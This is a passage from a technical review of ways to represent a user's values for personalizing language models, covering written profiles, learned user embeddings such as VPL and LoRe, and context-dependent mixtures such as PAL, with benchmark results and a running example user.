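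*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to choose between two good answers, only one of which met the user's personal criteria. The best score on any topic was 75.9%, which is similar to the EVALUESTEER result but not comparable, because the models saw no profile. Adding as many as ten of the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a short list of criteria for the current one. The past questions were raw history instead of written values, but the result again supports selecting what is relevant before judging.

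Even when a model uses the right line from a profile, it can give that line too much weight. *PersEvalBench* (2026) gives the example of a user with severe social anxiety who needs private one-on-one appointments and once added that she prefers female practitioners "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, a model may treat this mild preference as the main filter. Models can also bring in irrelevant lines. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that began its answer to a basic question about GDP by mentioning that the user was a retired police officer.

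Researchers have trouble measuring personalization automatically. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that scores from LLM judges such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlate at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized answers. Trained human raters also agree only moderately with one another, so part of the problem is that only the user knows what suits her.

### Vague words and invented details

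The phrase "strongly values independence" doesn't specify an exact strength. People seem to share a rough scale for such words. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) cites a 1959 survey by Norman Cliff in which adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" acted as fairly stable multipliers of the adjectives they modified. Models vary more, since the same intensity words shifted some of the models that Kim and colleagues tested much further than others. The same profile may therefore produce different advice when a user switches models. Writing "6 out of 10" removes some of the vagueness, but the model still has to translate a 6 into a response.

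Some things about a person are hard to put into words. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small Qwen model read a description of a user and tried to pick which of two texts was closer to that user's own writing. It was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A reward model trained on users' data did help select better texts, so the data contained a usable signal.

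Profile writers also add claims that the person's choices don't establish. Many different values could explain the same few choices, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder may just guess among them. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examines the claims models make about a user from only three facts, and sorts them into stated facts, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. For example, Hanne keeps her grandparents' holidays, so it is reasonable to infer that family matters to her, but concluding that she is politically conservative would be stereotyping.

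One remedy is to reward the profile writer for accuracy. The training method in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) includes a judge that compares each part of a profile with the evidence for it. This should reduce fabrications, but when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, the comparison can't settle which is right, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the user.

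### Examples or descriptions

Past choices predicted new ones at least as well as personas did in most of Ryan and colleagues' tests, and Sorensen and colleagues' decoder did better with a person's original ratings than with a profile written from them. The second result is unsurprising, because such a profile couldn't add information about the person. Examples can include details that nobody thought to describe, but they don't show why the person made a choice. If Hanne picks a cautious answer about taxes, she may respect the law or fear an audit, and one sentence of explanation would make clear which.

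In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) studied what makes a set of examples work. They tried to steer models towards groups, such as Nigerians or US Republicans, using survey questions paired with the group's answers. Instead of collecting these answers, they used a search procedure that started with random answers and changed them until a language model could predict each one as well as possible from the others.

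The resulting examples worked about as well as the groups' real answers. With them, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted 71.7% of held-out answers in a survey of 13 countries, compared with 71.2% using real examples. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Mahbub and colleagues then scrambled the examples so that the same number were correct but they no longer fitted together. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys. On the country survey, the model then did no better than when the prompt only named the group.

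This is good evidence that examples should form a recognizable pattern, but not that a system should make an individual's answers more consistent. The scrambled sets contained random errors, whereas a real person's unusual combinations may be accurate. A system that looks for coherence might well wrongly infer from Hanne's love of tradition that she dislikes novelty. Real answers can prevent such mistakes, especially if the system asks the questions whose answers are hardest to predict. Four real answers to questions chosen this way raised accuracy for Nigeria by over 30 points to 70%, compared with only 42% for four answers to random questions.

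The experiment also doesn't show whether examples work better than descriptions, because the only description it compared them with was little more than a group label. For an individual user, it seems best to store both a sentence stating the rule and an example or two showing how she applies it.

### Who can read the profile

A readable profile helps most when the user can correct it and the correction works. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested whether such corrections work for film recommendations. They edited users' written profiles to request more or less of 94 topics, from westerns to films in which the dog dies, and a small Llama model ranked films using the edited profiles. Requests for more succeeded for 89 topics, and requests for less succeeded for 76.

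When a profile included a request for less of a topic, the chance that a film with that topic ranked above one without it fell by only 2.7 percentage points on average, and the request had almost no effect on films in which the dog dies. The reduction grew to 16.8 points when Zhou and colleagues added a note to each film's description stating whether it contained the topic. The model had often been able to follow the request but had lacked information about which films it applied to. A second system, which ranked films by how similar their embeddings were to the profile's, recommended more films about a topic when the profile included a request for less of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that mentioning a topic, even to reject it, makes a profile's embedding more similar to those of films about it.

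Letting users correct a profile also raises the question of whether it should describe the user as she is or as she wants to be. Sorensen and colleagues see value in letting people compare the principles implied by their choices with those they endorse. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues noticed a chatbot imitating their habit of starting sentences with filler words and resolved to break the habit. Another thought that questionnaires are inaccurate because people flatter themselves, and chat-based profiles because the model lacks context. A system could present both versions and let the user choose. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) describes a similar interface, in which the user rates herself, an AI model rates her on the same statements, and she can inspect its ratings one by one.

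Anyone else who obtains a written profile can read it just as easily. If it leaks, people with no technical skill could learn, for example, that someone puts family loyalty above the law. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice matched to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a seller or a political campaign could use the same profile to influence her. They think no change to the method can prevent this and recommend telling users when content is tailored to their values and letting them withdraw consent. An embedding that people can't read would make a leak less damaging but would do little to prevent persuasion, since a system could still use it to tailor messages.

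Users could write their own profiles and leave out anything they want to keep private. A system could also store only which of eight shared profiles fits a user best, which would reveal less but lose exceptions like Hanne's. In either case, people can correct or delete only what they know about. Of 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory and Temporary Chat.

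### Hanne in three sentences

All six facts about Hanne fit into a short profile:

> Put independence first in her career decisions, but put following the rules first in legal matters. Never suggest revealing a friend's secrets. She keeps her grandparents' holidays strictly. She also loves novelty, and every year she takes up something she has never tried. Advice to her should be moderately blunt, about 6 on a scale from 0 (very soft) to 10 (brutal), because harshness puts her off.

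A model could still misread the profile. If she asks whether to start a project at work without approval, the model might treat company policy as a legal matter and tell her to wait. If she asks how to break a non-compete clause in her contract, both halves of the profile's first sentence apply, and she has to rely on the model to put the law first. The ban on revealing secrets could lead the model to refuse any discussion of a friend's illness, even when she only wants to know how to help.

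The model may overuse the second sentence, for example by mentioning her grandparents in an answer about train times. The effect of the third depends on how the model interprets a 6. The profile also omits how much independence outweighs the other things she wants from her career, which the weight vector gave as a number. If a freelance job offers slightly more freedom and much less security, the model has to guess whether she would prefer it.

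## Representing values as learned user embeddings

A user embedding is a set of numbers that the system fits directly to the choices a person makes between answers. Unlike a written profile, which contains only what somebody put into words, it can capture a taste that no list of values names. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether ten values, nineteen or some other list describes people best.

A new user also needs to answer only a few questions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, asked 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. Their system learned each person's embedding from the first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to them, without knowing where the test began. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a margin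 of error of about ten points. The system picks each question by finding the pair of answers where its current estimate is least certain. In a separate test, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

It isn't clear how much of the 67% win rate came from personalization. The study compared each adapted answer only with the default, not with an answer adapted to someone else, so a change that nearly everyone likes would also have raised the win rate. The system was also trained on simulated users who differed in seven attributes, such as preferred answer length, so the study is better evidence about style than about values.

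### Inferring a hidden user variable

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL). VPL treats whatever makes a user's choices differ from other people's as a hidden variable $z$, a list of numbers that the system can infer but not observe.

Training fits two networks together. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in $z$, so it produces a range of plausible embeddings instead of a single one. A reward model then scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ with $z$ as an extra input, which lets it give the same answer different scores for different users. Training maximizes

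$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

- $D_u$ is the set of comparisons from user $u$, and $q(z\mid D_u)$ is the encoder's output for that user. The system draws a random $z$ from it. The outer average runs over all users.
- $\log P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x,z)$ is the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the user prefers the answer she actually chose, $y^+$, to the one she rejected, $y^-$. It is high when $z$ helps to predict her choices.
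- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output is from $p(z)$, a standard normal distribution that is the same for everyone. For each number in $z$ it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1)$. That is 0 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and 0.82 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$.
- $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence counts.

The divergence term penalizes the encoder for encoding specific information about a user, which discourages it from memorizing her past choices. Poddar and colleagues would like to maximize the probability of the choices averaged over every possible $z$, but that takes too much computation, so they maximize this formula instead. With $\beta = 1$, the formula can never exceed the logarithm of that probability, so raising it raises the minimum value the logarithm can have.

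Because the encoder outputs a range of possible embeddings for a user, the system can measure its uncertainty and ask the questions that would reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed to reach the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues tested language models on two datasets with invented users. In Pets, two types of user rank four animals, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the middle two. On pairs where the types disagree, an ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 63% of choices and VPL predicted all of them. The harder dataset, UF-P, draws on UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers with separate scores for several qualities. Each type of user always picks the answer that scores higher on one quality. With two types, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, VPL predicted 75% of choices and the ordinary model 50%. With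 four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The encoder had to infer each user's embedding from two to eight answers to a fixed survey.

### Shared directions and personal weights

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, has a simpler structure. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with a pretrained reward model that turns a question and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$. The system learns $K$ directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, each also a list of 4,096 numbers, which all users share. Multiplying $e(x,y)$ by a direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the answer's score on that direction. A user's reward is the weighted sum of these scores:

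$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\; e(x,y)^\top v_k,\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k} w_{u,k}=1.$$

The weights $w_u$ are the user embedding. The formula is the same weighted sum used with a weight vector, but the system learns what to score instead of taking a list of named values from a psychologist. Training fits the directions and everyone's weights together, making the users' choices as probable as possible. For a new user, the system freezes the directions and fits only her weights. With ten directions, the shared part has 40,960 numbers and her embedding adds only ten, so a handful of comparisons can be enough.

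VPL instead estimates a new user's embedding by running her choices through the encoder once, with no fitting. This is faster, but it may benefit less from additional choices. Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with their own weighted-sum method, which resembles LoRe, using a model to judge answers on behalf of simulated users. With 5 choices per user, the adapted answers beat the defaults 78% of the time with VPL and 77% with the weighted sum. With 20 choices, the rates were 80% and 85%.

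### Two people who disagree

LoRe's weights can't be negative, which matters most when there is a single direction $v$. Let $d$ be answer A's score on $v$ minus answer B's. If user 1 prefers A and user 2 prefers B, their weights must satisfy

$$w_1 d>0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 d<0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_1 w_2 d^2<0.$$

Since $d^2$ is positive, one of the weights has to be negative. If $v$ stands for bluntness and no weight can be negative, the model can only represent users who like bluntness or are indifferent to it. LoRe's rule that the weights sum to 1 is stricter still, because with a single direction it gives every user a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward.

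Allowing negative weights fixes this. Adding the opposite direction, $-v$, works too, because non-negative weights $a$ and $b$ on the pair give

$$a v+b(-v)=(a-b)v,$$

which can point either way. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for instance, give $-0.6v$. If the weights have to sum to 1, the result can't exceed $v$ in length, but training can make $v$ itself longer.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) confirmed the algebra on 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes. With one direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, about as good as guessing, while signed weights predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe predicted 88.8%. They also traced LoRe's inflated published accuracies to a formatting error in its code.

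Requiring non-negative weights is less limiting with more directions than the one-direction case suggests, because a developer can largely make up for it by adding one direction. Three directions spaced evenly around a circle can reach every point of a plane with non-negative weights. In general, $K+1$ directions with non-negative weights can reach every point that $K$ directions can reach with signed weights.

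Neither fix helps people like Hanne who want two opposing values, in her case tradition and novelty, because equal weights on $v$ and $-v$ cancel to zero. To represent her, the system has to learn the two values as directions that aren't exact opposites.

### When the model ignores the user

VPL can fail in a way that is easy to miss because training appears normal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often ends up producing nearly the same output for every user, so the reward model learns to ignore it. Researchers had already seen this problem, called posterior collapse, in other models with hidden variables. It leaves an ordinary reward model that fits the average user.

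Kim and Kim suspect two causes. Choices between long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so $z$ is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full question and answer, from which it can predict many choices without $z$. Once $z$ contributes nothing, the objective favours an encoder that outputs $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for everyone, because this makes the divergence term zero.

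One test for collapse creates an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, which should strongly change a working encoder's output. On Pets, with an encoder built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the swap roughly flipped the signs of the means and left the spreads unchanged. With the 8-billion-parameter model, neither the means nor the spreads changed, so the encoder couldn't distinguish a user from their exact opposite.

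Their repair turns this mirror pattern into a training goal. It adds a penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of $\sigma^2$ and $\eta$ is a small weight, 0.1 in the main experiments. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The first half of the penalty therefore disappears when the reversed user's means point in exactly the opposite direction, and the second half disappears when the spreads follow the same pattern.

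Two further changes support the penalty. The first passes the encoder's bell-shaped distribution through a series of transformations that can give it a more complicated shape. Information that flips when the choices are swapped controls only the transformations' shifts, and information that stays the same controls only their stretching. The second has the reward model learn to adjust how much it relies on $z$ to how informative $z$ is.

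The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted.

| Dataset and Llama model | Ordinary reward model | VPL | VPL with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100 |
| UF-P, two types, 3B | 62.3 | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| UF-P, two types, 8B | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| UF-P, four types, 3B | 57.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| UF-P, four types, 8B | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

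With four types, VPL collapsed at every setting of $\beta$ that Kim and Kim tried. No number in $z$ varied noticeably between users, whereas 77% to 96% did with the repair. Such variation doesn't guarantee a useful embedding, though. With two types, about 90% of the numbers varied in the VPL runs shown in the table, yet VPL predicted choices no better than a model that knew nothing about the user. These results aren't directly comparable with the original ones, which look much better for VPL, because the ordinary model scored 12 points higher on two-type UF-P here than it had for Poddar and colleagues.

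The repair prevents collapse, but its benefit is modest outside the toy dataset. The gain of about five points is small given that the users were simulated and each followed one simple rule. When the encoder received only two to four comparisons per user, the repaired model's lead over the ordinary one shrank to about one point, which weakens the claim that a few choices are enough. Removing the mirror penalty lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5% in the smaller model but only from 62.2% to 62.1% in the larger one.

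Much of what people choose is uncontroversial, such as a correct answer over a wrong one, but a user with every choice reversed would want the wrong answer. Requiring the encoder to mirror such choices may use part of the embedding for a difference that no two real users have.

### Numbers without fixed meanings

Suppose the system has learned two directions and stores signed weights of (2, 1) for Hanne and (1, 2) for another user, Jonas. It would be natural to conclude that Hanne cares twice as much as Jonas about whatever the first direction measures. But now replace the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$, and adjust the weights to match:

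| | Original directions | Re-mixed directions |
|---|---|---|
| An answer's two scores | 3, 4 | 7, −1 |
| Hanne's weights | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Jonas's weights | 1, 2 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Hanne's reward | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10.5 − 0.5 = 10 |
| Jonas's reward | 3 + 8 = 11 | 10.5 + 0.5 = 11 |

Every reward is unchanged, for this answer and for any other. Yet in the re-mixed version Hanne and Jonas have the same first weight, and they differ in the sign of the second. The choices can't reveal which version is right, because both predict them equally well. In general, if $V$ contains the directions as columns and $R$ is any invertible matrix, then

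$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u)=Vw_u.$$

Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. The individual entries of $w_u$ have no fixed meaning, although the product $Vw_u$ (one combined direction for each user) and the rewards computed from it do. Two training runs on the same data can give the same user quite different embeddings, so a developer can't compare a user's old embedding with her new one, or label the third entry "tradition" and let her turn it up. The embeddings can also change in which users look most alike. For example, doubling $v_1$ and halving everyone's first weight doesn't change any prediction, but it brings users who differ mainly in that weight closer together.

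LoRe's restriction on weights rules out most re-mixings, but not all. If every user lies between two directions, the system could use two more extreme directions on the same line and give everyone more moderate weights. A user with weights of (1, 0) might become (0.75, 0.25) with no change in any prediction. VPL's embeddings can also change without affecting predictions, because rotating them all leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged and the reward model can undo the rotation in its first layer.

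A developer could treat the axes as a convention and choose a sensible set. Shenfeld and colleagues sorted their directions by how much of the difference between answers each one explained, then had GPT-4 suggest a label for each direction from its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", closely matched the attributes they had used to create their simulated users. Labels make an embedding easier to inspect, but a second model generates them and may misidentify what a direction measures, and developers have no list of real users' attributes to check the labels against.

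### Learning from anonymous choices

VPL and LoRe both need a record of which choices each person made. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) show in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* that a system can learn shared directions without such records. For each choice, the system subtracts the embedding of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. It then runs a principal component analysis on the differences to find the directions along which they vary most. The analysis doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, but the difference matters to people, so the system keeps both.

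Only a new user's own choices are tied to a person. The system weights each direction by how well it predicts those choices. If one direction gives her choice a probability of 0.8, the opposite direction gives it 0.2. If those are the only two directions, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves a net weight of 0.6 along the first.

The tests used simulated driving and robots, with invented users who each wanted one thing, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Trained on anonymous choices, the method predicted 72% to 94% of new users' choices, depending on the task. VPL, which was trained on choices labeled by user, predicted 50% to 75%, and Kalra and colleagues found that it collapsed in the larger and longer tasks. However, training on anonymous data hurt performance when the robot had to act. In a kitchen with four possible tasks, the method succeeded 5% of the time with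 anonymous data and 66% when the data showed which choices came from the same user.

The method may also work less well on chatbot conversations, because the directions along which choices vary most could reflect which options people happened to see rather than how the people differ. This risk is smaller when users want clearly different products, such as a kettle and a microwave.

### Training the words and the numbers together

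Another way to address the unreadability of embeddings is to compute them from readable text. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* describes BLUE, in which a small language model reads a shopper's history and writes several candidate profiles. A second, fixed model converts each profile into an embedding. Reinforcement learning then rewards the small model for profiles whose embeddings are close to the embedding of the product the person bought next and far from those of other products. It also rewards the small model for picking that product from a list after reading only the profile.

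After training on clothing purchases, BLUE was tested on ranking the next book a person would buy among 99 random ones. Given BLUE's profile of the person and their ten most recent purchases, the fixed model put the right book in the top ten 52% of the time, compared with 44% for a profile from the untrained writer and 22% for the purchases alone. Training without the embedding reward lowered the figure to 41%. Training without the text reward left the ranking unchanged, but a language model that read the profile and recent purchases then picked the next book correctly 63% of the time instead of 67%. The two rewards evidently improve profiles in different ways, and a profile that makes a good embedding is not necessarily as useful to a language model reading it.

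BLUE hasn't been tested on values, which are a much less clear target than someone's next purchase. Neither reward depends on whether the profile is true, so training would keep a false sentence that improves the ranking. Editing the text also may not change the numbers as the user intends. In the film experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a system that ranked films by embedding recommended more of a topic when asked for less of it.

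### Hanne in six numbers

Suppose Hanne makes 15 choices and the system stores her values as (0.9, −0.4, 1.2, 0.1, −0.7, 0.3). Six dimensions is a reasonable number, since Shenfeld and colleagues gained little from adding more when they had 40 choices per user. Hanne can't tell from the list whether it describes her accurately, but it could represent some things about her that a weight vector can't.

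Her reversal between career and law is one of them. Fixed weights on independence and rule-following couldn't capture it because the scores were the same in both situations. A learned direction scores the question and the answer together, so a single direction could give higher scores to daring answers about careers and to cautious answers about taxes. A direction could also represent her preference for a bluntness of 6 if it gave its highest scores to moderately blunt answers.

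The system will learn such directions only if enough other users share these patterns, since it keeps only the few that explain the most choices. If most people who love tradition dislike novelty, it will probably learn a single direction running from tradition to novelty and put Hanne near zero on it. Her 15 choices also have to reveal the pattern. If they are all about careers, the system will predict her attitude to the law from people who made similar career choices, and most of them may be comfortable with a risky tax return.

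The user's refusal to reveal a friend's secrets is the hardest of her values to learn. Randomly chosen comparisons would seldom involve a secret, and if she did reject an answer that revealed one, the weighted sum would record a dislike that a large enough benefit could outweigh. She would do better to state the rule in words and have the system store it separately.

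## Representing values as context-dependent mixtures

A learned embedding can represent Hanne's reversal between career and law only if enough other users share it. A context-dependent mixture could represent it for her individually by letting her weights change with the question.

Researchers use "mixture" to mean two things. It can mean a blend of typical users, so that a person is, say, 70% like one and 30% like another. It can also mean that a person's own priorities change with the question, so that independence counts heavily in one and lightly in the next. A blend of typical users can stay the same for every question, so blending alone doesn't capture a reversal in someone's priorities.

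### Blending prototype users

In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) built reward models of both kinds. Their system learns a small number of prototypes from everyone's choices. It describes each user by nonnegative weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ on those prototypes, with the weights summing to 1.

In Model A, every prototype is an ideal point $p_k$, and the user's own ideal point is the weighted average

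$$a = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_K p_K.$$

The model predicts that she will prefer the answer closest to it. Suppose one prototype likes a bluntness of 2 and another likes 10. Equal weights put Hanne at 6, which is right, and answers at 3 and 9 are equally far from her ideal. A plain weight on bluntness needed an extra squared term to do this. (In PAL itself, a neural network first maps answers and ideal points into a space where distances match people's judgements.)

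The same averaging misplaces her on tradition and novelty, because it puts her halfway between a strict traditionalist and a committed novelty seeker, as if she liked mildly traditional, mildly novel holidays.

Model B replaces each fixed point with a function $g_k(q)$, which gives the prototype's ideal for question $q$. The user's ideal is then

$$z(q) = w_1 g_1(q) + w_2 g_2(q) + \dots + w_K g_K(q),$$

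and an answer scores higher the better it lines up with $z(q)$. Let 1 stand for daring advice and −1 for cautious advice:

| | Question about career | Question about law |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prototype 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Hanne, with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Hanne's weights are the same in both columns, yet the model predicts that she wants daring career advice and cautious legal advice. This works only because the prototypes change sign between the two questions. If one prototype were daring about everything and the other cautious about everything, Hanne's ideal would be $w_1 - w_2$ for both questions, so it would have the same sign for both, whatever her weights. Model B is still a weighted sum with fixed personal weights, much like LoRe, and the context enters through functions that all users share.

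*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a later version that needs little data to place a new user. The dataset contains choices between summaries, where most users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. After 10 comparisons per new user, a version of Model B predicted 92% of their choices, compared with 55% for an earlier personalized method. But a preference for length is about the simplest difference two users could have, and it doesn't depend on the question.

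Results on less artificial data are much weaker. On real ratings of summaries, Chen and colleagues found that Model A predicted 59.7% of choices with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. They suspect the raters followed strict guidelines, which left little personal taste to learn. In the comparison by Ryan and colleagues, PAL and other learned embeddings did only slightly better than guessing.

### Multiplying priorities by relevance

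Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the question to decide which of a user's values count. Their stored profile has 19 centred scores, one per value. When a question arrives, a language model gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the two,

$$s_v = u_v \times r_v,$$

where $u_v$ is the user's score for value $v$ and $r_v$ is its relevance, and selects the two values with the highest products. Take a user who asks whether to give up a salaried job:

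| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Security | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Benevolence | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The system selects independence and security. It leaves out benevolence, this user's second-highest priority, because the question doesn't involve anyone she looks after. It puts achievement on a separate list of up to two relevant values that she ranks below her own average, and prompts the model to prioritize the selected values over those.

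The prompt leaves out the scores and describes the person as strongly valuing independence and security. The full-profile prompt that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for comparison would have labeled security "near average" at a score of 0.4, so the selection step has turned a mild priority into a strong one.

If the user ranks every relevant value below her average, the products of score and relevance for those values are all negative, so the formula selects irrelevant values, whose products are 0. The appendix describes the prompt as choosing only among relevant values, which avoids that result, but the prompt then presents the user as strongly valuing something she ranks low. Lower relevance also raises the product when a score is negative. A score of −1.0 with relevance 0.5 gives −0.5, which is higher than the −0.6 from a score of −0.6 with relevance 1, so the system selects the value that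 matters less to her and is less relevant to the question.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't discuss this case. It may be rare, because most of their scenarios probably involve several values. But a milder version arises whenever only one relevant value is above average, because the system still selects two. Selecting only values with positive products would be an easy fix. If there are none, the prompt could state which of the relevant values the user ranks higher, without calling any strong.

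### How well the selection works

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a photographer has won a six-month residency, but three older neighbours rely on the photographer for medicine deliveries and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night. They chose 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, from questionnaires answered by 959 Americans, and made the selection as varied as possible. They held back 132 scenarios for the final test, which gave 20,064 answers per personalization method.

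A second model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The main measure is the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's scores, counting only the values relevant to the scenario. It is 1 if the two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Another model scored each answer's logic from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

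| What the model received | Rank correlation | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Adding demographic information did not help. For a photographer who valued achievement and self-direction, the models without a value profile recommended staying at home, while all the value-based methods recommended the residency.

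Supplying selected values worked better than supplying the whole profile, as in EVALUESTEER, but the list of low priorities seems to account for most of the advantage. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed that list in a smaller test, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30, about the same as for the full profile. Including a user's low priorities appears to help at least as much as including her high ones.

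The fine-tuning used a separate small set of extra weights for each value, and how much it helps depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, the selected values alone reached 0.54 and fine-tuning raised that only to 0.59, perhaps because this model follows instructions better. If so, fine-tuning may add little to prompting in newer models.

Users who put self-enhancement first got the worst-matched answers. The best method reached 0.41 for users whose top value was dominance, compared with 0.61 for those who put protecting nature first. Personalization helped the dominance-first users at least as much, but they started lower, at −0.04 against 0.24, which suggests that the model's default advice conflicts with their priorities.

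People noticed much less of a change than the correlations suggest. In a check of the prompting method, 51 participants rated answers only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale for how strongly they expressed the selected values, and ratings for irrelevant values didn't change. This confirms the direction of the effect, but a reader comparing two answers might well miss the difference. The check didn't cover fine-tuned answers, which may differ more visibly. Human raters also saw a smaller loss of logic than the automatic judge did, scoring the fine-tuned answers 3.88 and the unpersonalized ones 4.10.

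The evaluation probably overstates somewhat how well the selection methods work, because the same kind of relevance label determines both which values the prompt names and which values count towards the score. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also did not ask users whether they found the advice better. They chose to measure its consistency with the profile, reasoning that how much users liked an answer would also depend on its other qualities.

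### Priorities that keep their order

This pipeline follows one of the two explanations for Hanne's reversal, in which her ranking stays fixed and the question determines which values are relevant. Suppose her profile has 1.2 for independence and 0.8 for rule-following. If the relevance model gives independence 0.5 and rule-following 1 for a tax question, multiplying weight by relevance gives 0.6 for independence and 0.8 for rule-following, so rule-following ranks higher. If the model gives both values 1, independence ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.8, and the reversal doesn't occur.

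A value can overtake a higher-ranked one only by being more relevant. Relevance is either 0.5 or 1 for any value that counts at all, so it can change the ratio between two scores by at most a factor of two. Hanne's 0.8 for rules could never overtake a 1.8 for independence unless independence didn't count at all. Relevance also can't change the sign of a score, so a value that she ranks below average overall can't become a priority in the one area where she cares about it.

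The limit of two selected values is also a problem for Hanne. If independence and rule-following are her top two values in both situations, the career prompt and the tax prompt contain the same description, that she strongly values both. Neither prompt includes which value ranks higher, so the model has to guess.

The relevance scores are also the same for every user. Someone with Hanne's profile who follows every rule at work but takes risks with taxes would get the same prompts as she does.

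*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) picks the six values most relevant to a question from a pool of 31, without using a profile of the user. It writes a separate comment steered towards each value, then has a model combine the comments. On health dilemmas, this raised the share of relevant values that Llama 2 7B covered from 21% to 36%. The method suits an Overton answer, which should show the range of reasonable views, but the mixture is not tailored to the person asking.

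Both systems have to keep their mixtures simple when they steer a model's activations. Zheng and colleagues steer one value at a time because combining several directions makes the output unstable and dilutes each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh steer at most two for much the same reason. A system may therefore store a rich mixture but be able to apply only a small part of it at once.

### What a person attends to

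A more radical option is to give up the list of general values and record what a person looks for in a particular kind of choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a set of criteria that a person attends to together when choosing, and that matter to her beyond the choice itself. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but that is only a practical condition. Her wish for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation is part of a value, because it reflects something she cares about in friendship.

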